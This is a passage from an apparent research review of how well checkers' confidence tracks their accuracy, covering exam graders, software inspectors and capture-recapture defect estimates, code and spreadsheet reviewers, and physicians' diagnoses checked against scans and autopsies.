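| Grade, Physics | 25% | 20% | 70% |
| Better script, History | 48% | 61% | 75% |
| Better script, Physics | 70% | 73% | 88% |

The examiners were clearly more accurate when they were very confident. This pattern remained when Gill and Bramley allowed for differences between examiners, so it was not just that the better examiners were more confident. The odds of a correct History grade were about half as high when an examiner was fairly confident as when very confident, and about a quarter as high when not confident. In Physics, examiners were no more accurate on grades when fairly confident than when not confident, and hardly more accurate when choosing between scripts.

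Even very confident judgements were often wrong. A History examiner who was very confident of a grade was right only about half the time. That looks like overconfidence, but we can't measure it exactly because examiners gave their confidence in words rather than percentages.

The ratings were less useful overall than they appear from the right-hand column. The published percentages and averages imply that the Physics examiners were very confident about only 54 of their 900 grades. Those high ratings were informative, but nearly all the examiners' right and wrong grades were in the two lower categories, where confidence distinguished right grades from wrong ones no better than chance. The area under the curve, pooled over examiners, is only about 0.54 for Physics grades and 0.61 for History grades, where 0.5 is chance.

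These data also show that comparing examiners with one another can be misleading. The correlation between examiners' average confidence and their overall grading accuracy is 0.54 among the six History examiners and 0.07 among the five Physics examiners, and neither is close to significant. A researcher who had collected only one figure from each examiner, as in the GCSE study, would have found no reliable sign that examiners knew anything about their own accuracy. They did know something, mostly about which of their own judgements to trust.

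What counts as correct matters here too. One Physics examiner matched the original grade on only 6% of scripts but put 87% of the pairs in the right order. This examiner could tell better work from worse and was probably applying a harsher standard, since the examiners' wrong grades were usually too low. Confidence in those grades would look misplaced against the official boundaries, though the examiner may have had good reason to be sure which work was better. The examiners were also choosing a grade, not looking for an error, so none of their judgements is quite the same as passing work as error-free.

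Exam boards could study confidence in ordinary marking with the seed scripts they already use. A marker would rate her confidence in every mark, because asking only about the seeds would reveal which scripts they were, and the board would compare her ratings on the seeds with the agreed marks. The main obstacle is that good markers make few mistakes. A marker who matches the agreed mark 94% of the time would get only three of 50 seeds wrong, far too few to tell whether she was less confident on those. She would need to mark several hundred seeds, unless the board pooled results across markers and accepted that it would learn little about any one of them.

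An exam board could observe more mistakes with fewer seeds by choosing difficult ones. In *Who should mark our science exams?*, Pointer compared science markers on the hardest-to-mark seeds and warned that these seeds probably exaggerated the differences between subjects. Hard seeds would also distort a study of confidence. Overconfidence tends to rise with difficulty, so markers would probably look more overconfident on hard seeds than they are in ordinary marking.

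## Software inspection: reviewers' estimates of the defects that remain

In software inspection, programmers' form of proofreading, people read code or a specification closely and list its defects. *Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) cites a literature review which found that inspections catch 57% of defects on average, only slightly more than the proofreaders' 53%. After an inspection, someone has to decide whether to pass the document on or order a reinspection, which is a second full reading. The easiest way to decide is to ask the inspectors what share of the defects they think they found.

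That works only if inspectors judge their misses better than the proofreaders, who overestimated their own detection rate by about 12 points. One group of professional programmers apparently judged their misses better than the proofreaders did.

### Thirty developers at Bosch

El Emam, Laitenberger and Harbich (1999), in *The Application of Subjective Estimates of Effectiveness to Controlling Software Inspections*, tested 30 professional developers at Bosch Telecom, a German telecommunications equipment maker. Each developer worked alone and used a one-page checklist of 27 questions to inspect one of three C modules, which were between 375 and 666 lines long. The developers wrote down every defect they found, then estimated what percentage of the module's defects they had caught.

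To know how many defects each module contained, the researchers had its author, or another very experienced developer, plant defects of the sort that testing usually finds. Some inspectors also reported genuine defects that nobody had planted, so the researchers added these to the list and rechecked everyone's reports against it. The final lists had 10, 8 and 11 defects.

An estimate of the share found implies a total. An inspector who finds 15 defects and thinks that this is 75% of them is implying that there were 20, so that 5 remain. El Emam and colleagues compared the implied total with the true one:

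relative error = (estimated total − true total) / true total

A negative relative error means that the inspector underestimated the number of defects and so overrated the inspection. The median relative error was zero, and about as many developers underrated their inspections as overrated them. This is very different from the results for proofreaders and from the findings of most research on overconfidence.

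Individual developers' estimates were often far off, however. The middle half of the relative errors in the implied total number of defects ran from −25% to +21%. If every developer had really found 50% of the defects, a quarter of them would have claimed to have found 67% or more, and another quarter 41% or less. One developer, who normally worked on a different platform, gave such a low estimate of the share he or she had found that the implied total was far too high.

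These errors understate how far off inspectors are about the defects that remain, because the total includes the defects they have already found. If there are ten defects and an inspector finds five, a relative error of −25% means she estimates a total of 7.5. She therefore thinks 2.5 defects remain when five do, which is a 50% error in the figure her team needs.

With only 30 people, the median is uncertain by roughly 13 points either way. The proofreaders found 53% of the errors on average and claimed to have found 66%, which corresponds to a relative error of about −20%. The developers were therefore probably less overconfident than the proofreaders, though perhaps not by much.

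### Defects that nobody found

The list of true defects consisted of those the researchers' colleagues had planted and any other real defects that inspectors reported. It could not include defects already in the code that every inspector missed. Any such defect makes the inspectors look better calibrated than they were.

An inspector who finds five of a module's ten listed defects, and estimates that she has found 50% of all its defects, has a relative error of zero. If the module also has two defects that nobody noticed, the true total is 12 and her relative error is −17%. Two or three hidden defects in each module would make the typical developer about as overconfident as the typical proofreader.

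There may have been fewer than that. The modules came from systems already in use, so testers and customers had presumably exposed the worst problems, and ten people read each module. But the inspectors found some defects that nobody had planted, so the code already contained errors. The proofreading passages were far shorter, and a spelling mistake is easier to rule out than a fault in a real-time telephone system. Some of the difference between the two results may therefore come from how complete the answer keys were.

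### Do the estimates show who did well?

A median of zero could arise even if all the inspectors had guessed the same typical detection rate, so it does not show that they knew whether they had done better or worse than usual.

El Emam and colleagues quote better evidence on this from a 1985 doctoral thesis by Richard Selby, who compared reading code with two ways of testing it. The correlation between people's estimates of their success and the share of faults they found was 0.57 overall and 0.79 among those who read the code. The Boggle players' guesses about their misses had no reliable correlation with their actual misses.

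But the correlation could arise even if code readers had no sense of what they had missed. If the programs had similar numbers of faults, someone who found two would know from the count alone that she had done worse than someone who found eight. Whether readers sense their misses or just count their finds hardly matters to a manager if the next program has a similar number of faults. It matters a lot if one program has far more faults than another, because ten finds could then mean a thorough inspection of good code or a poor inspection of bad code.

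### Deciding whether to inspect again

A team needs the estimate only to choose between passing a document and rereading it, so El Emam and colleagues also checked how often it led to the right choice. They compared using the estimates with a policy of never reinspecting, which is close to what happens in practice. El Emam and Laitenberger mention a survey at Hewlett-Packard in which over half of the respondents had never reinspected anything. The developers' estimates almost never did worse than that policy, whatever quality standard the researchers set, and did far better when the standard was strict.

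This test is too easy when the requirement is strict. If a company requires an inspector to find 95% of the defects, nearly every inspection falls short, so never reinspecting is nearly always wrong. A manager could be right nearly every time by reinspecting everything, without asking for estimates. The study did not test that policy, so the largest gains may owe little to what the inspectors knew about the defects they missed.

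Biffl and Halling (2001), in *Investigating reinspection decision accuracy regarding product-quality and cost-benefit estimates*, tested rules for deciding whether to reinspect a document. They used data from a large experiment in which people inspected and then reinspected a requirements document, which sets out what a program should do. One rule was to reinspect if too many defects seemed to remain. They found this rule especially sensitive to estimates that are too low, which let bad documents pass as good.

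A small error in the estimated total can change whether a document is reinspected. If a document has 20 defects and the inspectors find 13, 7 remain, so a company that reinspects whenever more than 5 remain should reinspect it. But if the inspectors estimate the total at 17, only 15% too low, they will think that 4 remain and the document will pass. A quarter of the Bosch developers underestimated the total by at least 25%.

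The rule also tends to send a document back whenever the first inspection found a lot of defects. A team that finds 40 defects and believes this is 80% of them will expect another 10, while a team that finds 10 and believes the same will expect only 2 or 3. Biffl and Halling recommend also using a second rule, based on whether a reinspection would probably catch enough defects to justify its cost. The second rule was less sensitive to mistakes in the estimate.

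Neither experiment put inspectors under real deadline pressure. El Emam and colleagues warn that a team running late might exaggerate its success to get a document through, and suggest holding inspectors accountable for the quality of what they pass. Accountability would work best if someone later counted the defects the inspectors missed. The count would also give them feedback on their estimates.

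### Estimating defects from the overlap between reviewers

There is a way to estimate the remaining defects without asking anyone to judge their own work. Suppose that two reviewers read the same code separately. One finds 12 defects, the other finds 10, and 6 of these are the same. The second reviewer has found 6 of the first reviewer's 12, or half. If she also found half of all the defects in the code, her 10 are half of the total, which must be 20:

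estimated total = (12 × 10) / 6 = 20

Between them the reviewers have found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different defects, so an estimated 4 remain.

Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations. They catch some animals, mark them, release them, and see how many in the next catch have marks. The simple formula can be biased when the counts are small, so Chapman's version adds one to each count and subtracts one from the result. Here it gives (13 × 11) / 7 − 1, or about 19.4. El Emam and Laitenberger simulated two-person code inspections under 48 sets of conditions and found that Chapman's version led to the best decisions about reinspection.

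The simple formula assumes every defect is equally easy to find. Real defects vary in difficulty, which makes the estimate too low. The table compares two invented documents, each with 20 defects. In the first, each reviewer has a 50% chance of finding each defect. In the second, the chance is 90% for each of ten easy defects and 10% for each of ten hard ones. The figures are averages.

| | All defects equally hard | Ten easy and ten hard |
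| --- | --- | --- |
| Found by each reviewer | 10 | 10 |
| Found by both | 5 | 8.2 |
| Found by at least one | 15 | 11.8 |
| Estimated total | 20 | 12.2 |
| Estimated to remain | 5 | 0.4 |
| Really remaining | 5 | 8.2 |

Each reviewer finds half the defects in each document. In the second document, they mostly find the same easy ones, and the large overlap makes it look as though almost none remain. The formula would also leave out any defects that neither reviewer could ever see. An expert's answer key has the same weakness when the expert reads the same way as the checker.

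The estimate can also be too high. If one reviewer concentrates on security and the other on calculations, they will find few of the same defects, even if together they find nearly all of them.

Experiments suggest that people tend to miss the same errors. In Panko (1999), *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, 60 students looked for eight errors planted in a spreadsheet and caught 63% of them when working alone. They then met in groups of three. If their misses had been independent, all three members of a typical group would have missed only 0.37³, or 5%, of the errors, and the group should have found the other 95%. *An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction* (2008) reports that the groups found 83%, and that they gained only by pooling what their members had already found. Some groups may have rejected errors that a member had correctly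 identified, but most of the gap probably arose because some errors were hard for everyone to find.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam ran an early test of the method by having people look for spelling and grammar mistakes in a text. The method underestimated the number of mistakes. Making separate estimates for the mistakes that many readers found and those that few found brought the total closer to the true number.

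### Asking reviewers against counting the overlap

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) tested six versions of capture-recapture on the work of professional inspectors at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. The inspectors had read requirements documents with between 15 and 29 known defects, and the researchers combined their results to simulate teams of different sizes. The estimates were generally too low. The researchers considered a version satisfactory if its typical error was within 20% and it gave no wildly wrong estimates, and no version met that standard with two or three inspectors. A version that allows for some defects being harder to find than others was typically 27% too low with three inspectors, but did much better with four or more.

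The apparent advantage of asking one Bosch developer over comparing two or three NASA inspectors is uncertain, because the two groups read different kinds of document and the answer keys differed. The NASA key listed defects found in later stages of development, so it could include problems that every reader of the original document had missed.

Two experiments compared reviewers' estimates with objective methods and got conflicting results. In *Investigating the accuracy of defect estimation models for individuals and teams* (Biffl, Halling and Köszegi, 2003), 177 people in 30 teams at a university inspected a requirements document. The team members' combined estimates were more accurate and less variable than individual estimates, and also beat one of the best objective methods. In *Team-based fault content estimation in the software inspection process* (Thelin, 2004), which used 82 reviewers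 at two universities, objective methods beat the reviewers' estimates. Thelin noted that this contradicted earlier studies.

Reading technique, meaning the instructions that tell an inspector what to look for, may account for part of the disagreement. Biffl and colleagues found that it considerably affected the accuracy of inspectors' estimates. *Investigating the impact of reading techniques* reports an experiment with students in Vienna in which the choice between two techniques made little difference to estimates of the number of defects. The effect of reading technique is therefore uncertain, and an organisation that wants to know which method suits it would have to try both on its own documents.

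With only two reviewers, there is a good case for asking them how many defects they think remain. Wohlin, Petersson and colleagues (2001), in *Defect content estimation for two reviewers*, warn that with so few it is difficult or even impossible to get reliable estimates from the overlap between the defects each reviewer finds. A reviewer can also draw on experience that the overlap doesn't reflect. If she remembers that the last three modules of this kind failed because of timing faults that nobody noticed in review, she can add a few defects to her estimate. El Emam and colleagues suggest starting from the reviewers' estimates and adjusting them based on the overlap.

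### Confidence in modern code review

Most programmers now review code less formally. A colleague reads a proposed change and comments on it, and nobody asks her to estimate how many defects she missed. In experiments on this kind of review, researchers usually count the bugs people find. The few who ask about confidence don't do so in a way that shows whether it tracks the number of bugs missed.

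Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, planted 48 problems in 12 small programs and had 29 developers review them, sometimes with no automated help. After each review, the developers rated their confidence in it. Like the exam markers' "accurately", these ratings don't correspond to any particular share of problems found, so they cannot show overconfidence. The question is also ambiguous, because a developer who is sure that her three comments are right could truthfully report high confidence even if she suspects that she missed several other problems.

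The ratings could still be used to check whether the more confident reviewers missed fewer defects. The study mainly compared reviews done with and without automated help, but the researchers have published their data, and 24 of the reviews were done without help. That is enough to detect a strong relationship, but not a moderate one.

*Less is More* (2022), a security experiment, came close to collecting the data needed. Participants reviewed code containing two vulnerabilities, and the researchers showed them where the vulnerabilities were before asking about their performance. In the Boggle experiments, people judged themselves quite differently once they knew what they had missed. One extra question before the vulnerabilities were revealed would have recorded how sure each reviewer was that the code was safe.

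### Spreadsheets

Spreadsheets are also programs, but the people who write them rarely inspect them. *Thinking is Bad* (2008) reports that individuals find 50% to 60% of the errors planted in a spreadsheet, similar to the 40% to 60% that one person finds when inspecting software. The clearest evidence on confidence comes from people who judged whether spreadsheets they had built were correct.

In the first experiment in Panko (2008), *Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development*, business students built a two-year income forecast from a written description and then estimated the probability that they had made an error. Those who worked alone estimated 18% on average, but 86% of them had made an error. When Panko later showed a class these results and asked who thought they were among the few with no errors, well over half of those who had worked alone raised their hands.

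Other students worked in groups of three. They estimated a 13% chance of an error, and 27% of the groups had made one. The groups were no less confident in their work, so the gap was much smaller only because they made fewer mistakes.

These students were estimating the chance that a whole spreadsheet was free of errors, which is harder to judge than a detection rate. Panko's second experiment shows how badly people can combine the chances of error in individual cells. On average, students put their chance of making an error in any one cell at 12.5%. One of the tasks needed 42 cells. If each had a 12.5% chance of being wrong, independently of the rest, the chance of at least one error would be 1 − 0.875⁴², or 99.6%. The students' estimates for the whole spreadsheet were well below that.

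Panko also tried to reduce the overconfidence. He told half of the students that 80% of earlier students had made errors on one of the two tasks and 40% on the other. Before starting, these students expected to make an error 56% of the time on average, compared with 37% for the rest. By the end, the figures had dropped to 43% and 31%, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. Panko suggests that people grow more confident as they catch and correct mistakes while working. If this is also true of checkers, each error they catch may make them feel more thorough, when it should also make them suspect that there are others.

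Of the 28 students with the warning, 7 (25%) got both spreadsheets right, compared with 2 of the 27 (7%) without it. With groups this small, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction about 8% of the time.

Automatic tests may correct overconfidence better than a warning does. In *Spreadsheet Guardian* (2016), participants changed an existing spreadsheet and then rated how sure they were that its results were correct. Those who had a tool for catching errors judged this much more realistically than those who did not, perhaps because the tool pointed out some of their mistakes.

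### Why inspectors might do better than proofreaders

Panko argues that experts judge their own accuracy well only if they get regular, detailed feedback on it. He cites bridge players, who see how every hand turns out and are well calibrated, and blackjack dealers, who don't need to think about the outcome and are no better calibrated than anyone else. Software inspection can provide such feedback, because one of its original rules requires the team to report its results after every inspection.

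Inspectors may also have records from which they can estimate roughly how many defects to expect, whereas the proofreaders had to guess. If a company knows that its new code usually has 20 defects per thousand lines, an inspector who finds five in a 500-line module can work out that she has probably found half. Padberg, in *Empirical Interval Estimates for the Defect Content After an Inspection*, based a method on such records and found that it clearly outperformed existing ones on a well-known set of inspection data. However, a past average can't be used to distinguish an unusually good module from a careless inspection, because the inspector finds fewer defects than usual in both cases.

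Finally, teams can pool their estimates, so one person's overconfidence offsets another's underconfidence. Pooling probably explains much of the improvement Biffl and colleagues saw. It would not have helped the proofreaders as much, because most of their mistakes were in the same direction.

None of this explains the result at Bosch. Formal inspection was new to those developers, they gave their estimates alone, and they got feedback only afterwards. They estimated for a whole document, but so did the proofreaders. They had also just been trained in inspection, which may have made them more cautious. Programmers may also learn modesty from programming, because a program that looks right so often fails when it runs. In that case, more experienced developers should have given more accurate estimates, but El Emam and colleagues found no significant link between experience and accuracy. Hidden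 defects remain a simpler explanation for at least part of the result.

Companies that want better estimates of the remaining defects should therefore not rely on programmers' natural ability. They can give inspectors feedback, but a report written straight after an inspection lists only the defects that somebody found. Each inspector can learn from it which defects she missed and her colleagues caught. To learn about the defects they all missed, inspectors would have to hear about the bugs that testers and customers find months later, and someone would have to trace each bug back to the inspection that missed it.

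## Medical diagnosis: case studies on paper, image reading and autopsies

Physicians have long used autopsies to find errors that were missed, while programmers rarely hear about the bugs that a whole inspection team missed. Medicine also has the largest body of research on how well professionals' confidence matches their accuracy.

Most of this research studies physicians who have to come up with an answer, which is a slightly different task from grading somebody else's. A grader who guessed would be right about half the time, but a physician who named diseases at random would almost never be right, so a physician's accuracy can fall much further. The physician also has positive evidence for her answer, because some of the symptoms fit it, while a grader who passes an answer may only have failed to notice an error. The two tasks are closest when a physician reviews a colleague's diagnosis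 or reports that a scan looks normal.

### Written cases

In *Physicians' diagnostic accuracy, confidence, and resource requests*, Meyer, Payne, Meeks and colleagues (2013) gave 118 American general internists four written cases, two easier and two harder. The physicians read each case in four stages: the patient's history, the physical examination, general test results, and the test that settled the diagnosis. After each stage they named up to three possible diagnoses and rated their confidence from 0 to 10.

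They correctly diagnosed 55.3% of the easier cases but only 5.8% of the harder ones, while their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4 out of 10. If 7.2 means 72% sure, they were overconfident by about 17 percentage points on the easier cases and 58 on the harder ones. These gaps are rough because a rating out of ten is not quite a probability, but confidence fell much less than accuracy however one reads the scale.

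Part of the gap may come from the choice of cases. Gigerenzer and colleagues argued that people look overconfident in quiz research when researchers pick questions on which a normally good clue fails. Suppose 100 patients have the same symptoms, 64 from a common disease and 36 from something rarer. A physician who diagnoses the common disease every time, with 64% confidence, is perfectly calibrated across all 100. If researchers turn two of the 36 into test cases, she will get both wrong and look overconfident by 64 percentage points. This explanation is weaker for the later stages of a case, when test results should have made physicians doubt the common disease, and it does not explain why they were overconfident on the easier cases too.

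Physicians who were more confident asked for fewer additional tests. This is sensible if confidence tracks accuracy, but their confidence barely differed between the cases they usually got wrong and those they usually got right. But they asked for more reference materials on the harder cases, so they had some sense of the difficulty.

*The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy* (2021) reports a similar pattern in an experiment with more than a hundred internal medicine residents, who are qualified doctors still training in a specialty. Residents with higher average confidence were hardly more accurate than the rest (R² = 0.03, a correlation of about 0.17). Yet residents rated the cases they got wrong as more complex than those they got right, and said they had put more effort into them. As with the exam markers, each person had some knowledge of their own cases that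 a comparison between people did not show.

The residents made little use of this knowledge. They wanted to consult another resource on 68% of the cases they got wrong and 59% of those they got right, a difference that was not statistically significant. They wanted help with 63% of cases overall, and choosing that many at random would have covered, on average, 63% of the wrong diagnoses, only five points fewer than their own choices did.

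### Why confidence and accuracy come apart

The broadest summary of this research is *Confidence and Certainty in Medical Diagnoses within Acute Healthcare*, by Aiyer, Higham and Yeung, published in *BMJ Quality & Safety* in December 2025. They found 77 studies in which clinicians reported their confidence in a diagnosis. Only 33 of these analysed calibration, meaning how well confidence matched accuracy. Another 24 measured both without analysing calibration, and 20 did not measure accuracy at all, mostly because they involved real patients whose true condition nobody knew for certain.

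Confidence often failed to match accuracy, with overconfidence in some studies and underconfidence in others. The studies measured calibration in different ways. Thirteen used average confidence minus accuracy, 11 used the difference in confidence between right and wrong diagnoses, and 13 used a correlation or regression (some used more than one measure). Ada, the invented grader who gave every answer 80%, would do well on the first measure but fail the second. Aiyer and colleagues did not assess the quality of the studies, so their review is better evidence that miscalibration is common than of how large it is.

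In one proposed model of the mismatch between physicians' confidence and accuracy, accuracy depends more on how much a physician knows, the quality of the information she gathers and how well she interprets it. Confidence depends more on her years of experience and the quantity of information. A physician who orders five tests, none of which can distinguish between two diseases, would become more confident but no more accurate.

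Two of the older experiments in the review support the part about quantity. In one, clinicians were more confident when they had extra information about a patient, even though it had no diagnostic value. In the other, they were more confident when they were given all the available information than when they had to gather it themselves. A peer reviewer might similarly trust a paper more because it has a long appendix, even if the appendix doesn't bear on the main claim.

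The evidence gives less support to the model's claim that years of practice raise confidence but not accuracy. That claim implies that physicians grow more overconfident as they age, but one study in the review found that medical students' calibration improved with years of education and not with medical knowledge. This finding is consistent with the model if students start out underconfident, as several studies of trainees found, because gaining confidence would then improve their calibration until their confidence exceeded their accuracy. Aiyer and colleagues also report that experienced clinicians seem better at recognising complex cases and lowering their confidence, although experience did not improve calibration in every study.

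In the experiments closest to grading, clinicians start with a diagnosis someone else has suggested, such as one in a family doctor's referral letter. They find these early suggestions hard to ignore, are more confident in them, and consider fewer alternatives. A grader always starts with the student's answer, so she may face the same problem.

Most of the 77 studies used written cases, which may misrepresent ordinary practice. In one comparison, nurses were less accurate and less confident in a realistic simulation than on paper. Other studies found that interruptions and busy shifts lowered clinicians' confidence, but could not show whether accuracy fell too. If accuracy fell by more than confidence did, a physician could be more overconfident than usual despite feeling less sure.

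Aiyer and colleagues also looked at how clinicians' confidence relates to their decisions. In one study, less confident hospital physicians ordered more tests, but another study linked higher confidence to more referrals to specialists. A hospital therefore cannot assume that the less confident physicians are the ones who will ask for a second opinion.

### Reading scans and tissue samples

A radiologist who overlooks a tumour and reports the scan as normal has missed an error, just as a proofreader does when she overlooks a typo. In 18 of the 77 studies, clinicians interpreted images such as X-rays or heart tracings. But Aiyer and colleagues do not separate confidence in "normal" readings from confidence in abnormal ones, and the two could differ a great deal. In the experiments on faint images, confidence was a poorer guide to accuracy when people said nothing was there.

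In one of these studies, by Fawver and colleagues (2020), a misleading patient history led both novice and experienced readers towards the wrong diagnosis, while their confidence stayed fairly high. Among pathologists, who diagnose disease from tissue samples, those whose confidence was closer to their accuracy were more likely to request further tests when they were unsure. By contrast, most of the residents' doubts about written cases did not lead to action.

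Seven studies in the review found that specialised imaging, including MRI and CT, also made the physicians who ordered it more confident. This is reasonable if the images contain useful information, but greater confidence does not mean that the diagnoses improved. Aiyer and colleagues warn against treating higher confidence as a goal in itself.

In screening, a radiologist can be almost certain of a wrong "normal" reading without being overconfident, because nearly all the scans really are normal. Suppose she reads 1,000 scans, ten of which show cancer. She catches eight of the cancers and wrongly flags about 50 healthy patients. All but two of the roughly 942 scans she passes are normal, so she should be 99.8% sure of a typical one. If she was just as sure about the two cancers she missed, a fifth of the total, that would show only that she could not tell those scans from the others she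 passed.

An experiment with so few cancers would need an enormous number of scans, so researchers usually add more scans that show cancer. A radiologist who keeps her usual confidence will then look overconfident even if she reads scans as well as ever, like the grader with the weaker class.

To study radiologists' confidence when they call a scan normal, researchers should therefore tell them roughly how many scans show disease, ask them to rate every scan, and analyse the scans they called normal separately. Researchers could use old scans from patients who later developed cancer, but would have to decide whether each tumour was already visible. Experts who know where the tumour later appeared may easily see it in the earlier scan and so count as a miss something that no radiologist could have reported at the time.

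### Certainty before death and findings afterwards

An autopsy can show that a diagnosis was wrong and can also reveal a disease nobody suspected. Several studies have compared these findings with how certain the clinicians were while the patient was alive.

Britton (1974) studied 400 consecutive deaths in a department of internal medicine, of which 383 (96%) were followed by an autopsy. The clinicians' main cause of death was right in 57% of cases and wrong in 30%, and in the other 13% they could not make a definite diagnosis. They made fewer errors when they were fairly certain than when they thought a diagnosis only probable. Cameron and McGoogan (1981), in *A prospective study of 1152 hospital autopsies*, also found that clinicians' confidence was fairly closely related to how often the autopsy confirmed their main diagnosis. Cameron, McGoogan and Watson (1980), in *Necropsy*, sought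 an autopsy for every death in selected hospital units and obtained one for 65%, compared with the usual 30%.

The fourth study seems to contradict the others. In *Should we confirm our clinical diagnostic certainty by autopsies?*, Podbregar, Voga, Krivec and colleagues (2001) reviewed the records of 126 patients who died in an intensive care unit. They sorted the diagnoses into three levels of certainty and concluded that none predicted what the autopsy found.

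| | Certainty of diagnosis | Share wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Britton | Fairly certain, patients under 70 | 15% |
| Cameron, McGoogan and Watson | Certain | 10% |
| Cameron and McGoogan | Fairly certain | About 25% |
| Podbregar and colleagues | Complete certainty | 40% |

The last figure is high partly because it includes any relevant new finding, even one that would probably not have changed the treatment. Only about 9% of the completely certain diagnoses involved an error that was fatal but potentially treatable.

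Podbregar and colleagues' conclusion is also too strong for their data. Their conference abstract, *Diagnostic accuracy in the medical intensive care unit* (2001), reports that the diagnosis was fully correct in 60% of the completely certain cases, 40% of those with minor uncertainty and 34% of those with major uncertainty. They describe these differences as not significant. But the percentages imply counts of 35 out of 58, 12 out of 30 and 13 out of 38, and a standard chi-squared test on those counts gives a p-value of about 0.03. They may have run a single test across fully correct diagnoses, minor errors and serious errors, which gives about 0.11.

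The certainty levels distinguish fully correct diagnoses from the rest with an area under the curve of about 0.63, slightly higher than the History examiners' figure for grades. For distinguishing serious errors from everything else, the area is only 0.53, close to chance, but 12 serious errors are too few to rule out a useful relationship. The certainty levels also came from a review of records after the patients had died, so they may not match how sure the clinicians felt at the time.

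All four studies therefore suggest that certainty is some guide to accuracy, but all four also found many errors among the most certain diagnoses. Whether the clinicians were overconfident depends partly on what the words mean. Someone who is "fairly certain" and is right three times in four may have meant a 75% chance of being right. "Certain" leaves less room for error, though a 10% error rate is half the 20% that Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff reported for general-knowledge questions.

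These figures cover only the diagnoses that clinicians made. Diseases they never suspected are most like the errors a proofreader misses. In Britton's study, 46% of the disorders that contributed to a death went unrecognised while the patient was alive. Among the same patients, a fairly certain diagnosis of a heart attack was seldom wrong, but clinicians often missed heart attacks, especially in people already known to have chronic heart disease. A physician could therefore be right to trust every heart attack diagnosis she made and still have little idea how many heart attacks she had missed.

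Shojania, a physician who studies diagnostic error, points out in *Autopsy Revelation* (2004) that a missed diagnosis is not always a mistake, because some diseases are very hard to detect in a living patient. The physician may not be to blame for such a miss, but she should still be less confident when the available tests could not have revealed the disease.

### Which deaths lead to an autopsy

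Podbregar and colleagues found that autopsies were more common when the diagnosis had been uncertain. This partly supports clinicians, who often dismiss high error rates at autopsy by saying that pathologists see only the puzzling cases. But this selection affects some figures much more than others.

Suppose 1,000 patients die. Their physicians were certain of 800 diagnoses, 10% of which were wrong, and uncertain of 200, 40% of which were wrong, so 16% of all the diagnoses were wrong. If the hospital autopsies 40 of the certain cases and 100 of the uncertain ones, pathologists will find about 4 errors in the first group and 40 in the second. The error rate among autopsied patients will be about 31%, nearly double the true rate, but the rates within the two groups will still be about 10% and 40%.

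Choosing more of the uncertain cases for autopsy does not distort the error rate at each level of certainty, which is the rate needed to measure calibration. That rate is distorted only if the autopsied patients differ from others at the same level, for instance because families ask for an autopsy when a death seems odd. Britton's study avoids nearly all of this distortion because 96% of the patients had an autopsy, and 15% of the fairly certain diagnoses in younger patients were still wrong. The clinicians themselves decided the final cause of death after seeing the autopsy results, so if anything they may have judged their original diagnoses too leniently.

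Autopsy studies can't include patients who survived. If correct diagnoses save lives, they will be less common among patients who died than among all patients. If 85% of a physician's fairly certain diagnoses were correct among patients who died, the share could be higher among all her patients.

Low autopsy rates can also make physicians look better than they are. *Overestimation of clinical diagnostic performance caused by low necropsy rates* (2005) examines this problem for three conditions, including blood clots in the lungs. Suppose 100 people die with such a clot and physicians had diagnosed 70 of them, a detection rate of 70%. If pathologists autopsy only one in ten of the other 30, they will find three missed clots, and the detection rate will appear to be 70 out of 73, or 96%.

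Hospitals would need few autopsies if physicians knew which ones to ask for. Shojania thinks they do not, partly because error rates in a review he led varied only modestly with the share of deaths autopsied. But his figures imply that physicians choose better than he suggests. By those figures, autopsies would reveal major errors in about 8% of cases if a modern American hospital autopsied every death, and in nearly a quarter if it autopsied only about 5%. In a hospital with 1,000 deaths, 50 autopsies would therefore find about 12 of the 80 major errors, three times the four expected from a random choice, and leave about 68 undiscovered.

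That estimate depends on comparing hospitals that may differ in other ways, and evidence from within hospitals is less favourable. Cameron, McGoogan and Watson recorded whether physicians would have requested an autopsy. The main diagnosis was wrong in 15% of the cases where they would have requested one and 14% of those where they would not. Yet only 10% of the diagnoses they called certain were wrong, compared with 15% of all main diagnoses. Their stated certainty seems to have given some indication of error that they did not use when deciding which deaths to investigate. They may have wanted autopsies for other reasons, such as interest in the disease.

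Clinicians who become more certain of their diagnoses may also check them less often. *Death certification* compares 742 autopsies from 1975 with 833 from 1984 and reports that clinicians had become significantly more certain of the cause of death, almost entirely because they were surer about diseases of the heart and circulation. Wrong and missed diagnoses were common in both years, so the autopsies did not justify the added certainty, but clinicians had also become less interested in having autopsies done. By 1994, according to Shojania, American hospitals were performing autopsies after fewer than 6% of deaths, excluding forensic cases, down from 40–50% a generation earlier.

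### Attempts to improve calibration

Aiyer and colleagues conclude that feedback during training can help, and cite two experiments. Staal and colleagues (2023) found that feedback improved calibration among medical interns. *Improving medical residents' self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy* (Kuhn, van den Berg, Mamede and colleagues, 2022) is weaker support, because telling residents the correct diagnosis after each case did not improve their calibration on difficult cases. Meyer and colleagues found the worst overconfidence on difficult cases, so feedback may help least with the cases where physicians most need it.

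In one experiment with a computer tutoring system, asking clinicians to explicitly consider alternative diagnoses improved both their accuracy and their calibration. But when researchers prompted physicians to think about "red flags", the warning signs of a serious disease, the physicians became more confident on the simpler cases but no more accurate. Training courses do not seem to have improved calibration either.

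Aiyer and colleagues suggest that clinicians need explicit instructions, because asking them to reflect without guidance does not seem to work. The two studies they cite for this do not fit the claim well, so the contrast between guided and unguided reflection is not well established. According to its title, a paper by Lambe, Hevey and Kelly (2018) found that *guided* reflection had no effect on medical students' accuracy. In *Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration* (2019), Costa Filho and colleagues tested a structured procedure for weighing the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis. They found that it made diagnoses in dermatology more accurate, though their sample was small.

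Studies of computer programs that suggest a diagnosis have found mixed results for physicians' confidence. In one study, physicians who used such a program became both more confident and more accurate. In another, adopting the computer's diagnosis was not associated with higher confidence. In two more, physicians were less confident in the decisions where they had used the computer's advice, but the advice may not have lowered their confidence, because people may turn to a computer mainly when they are already unsure. These were mostly older systems, and experiments with language models should be considered separately.

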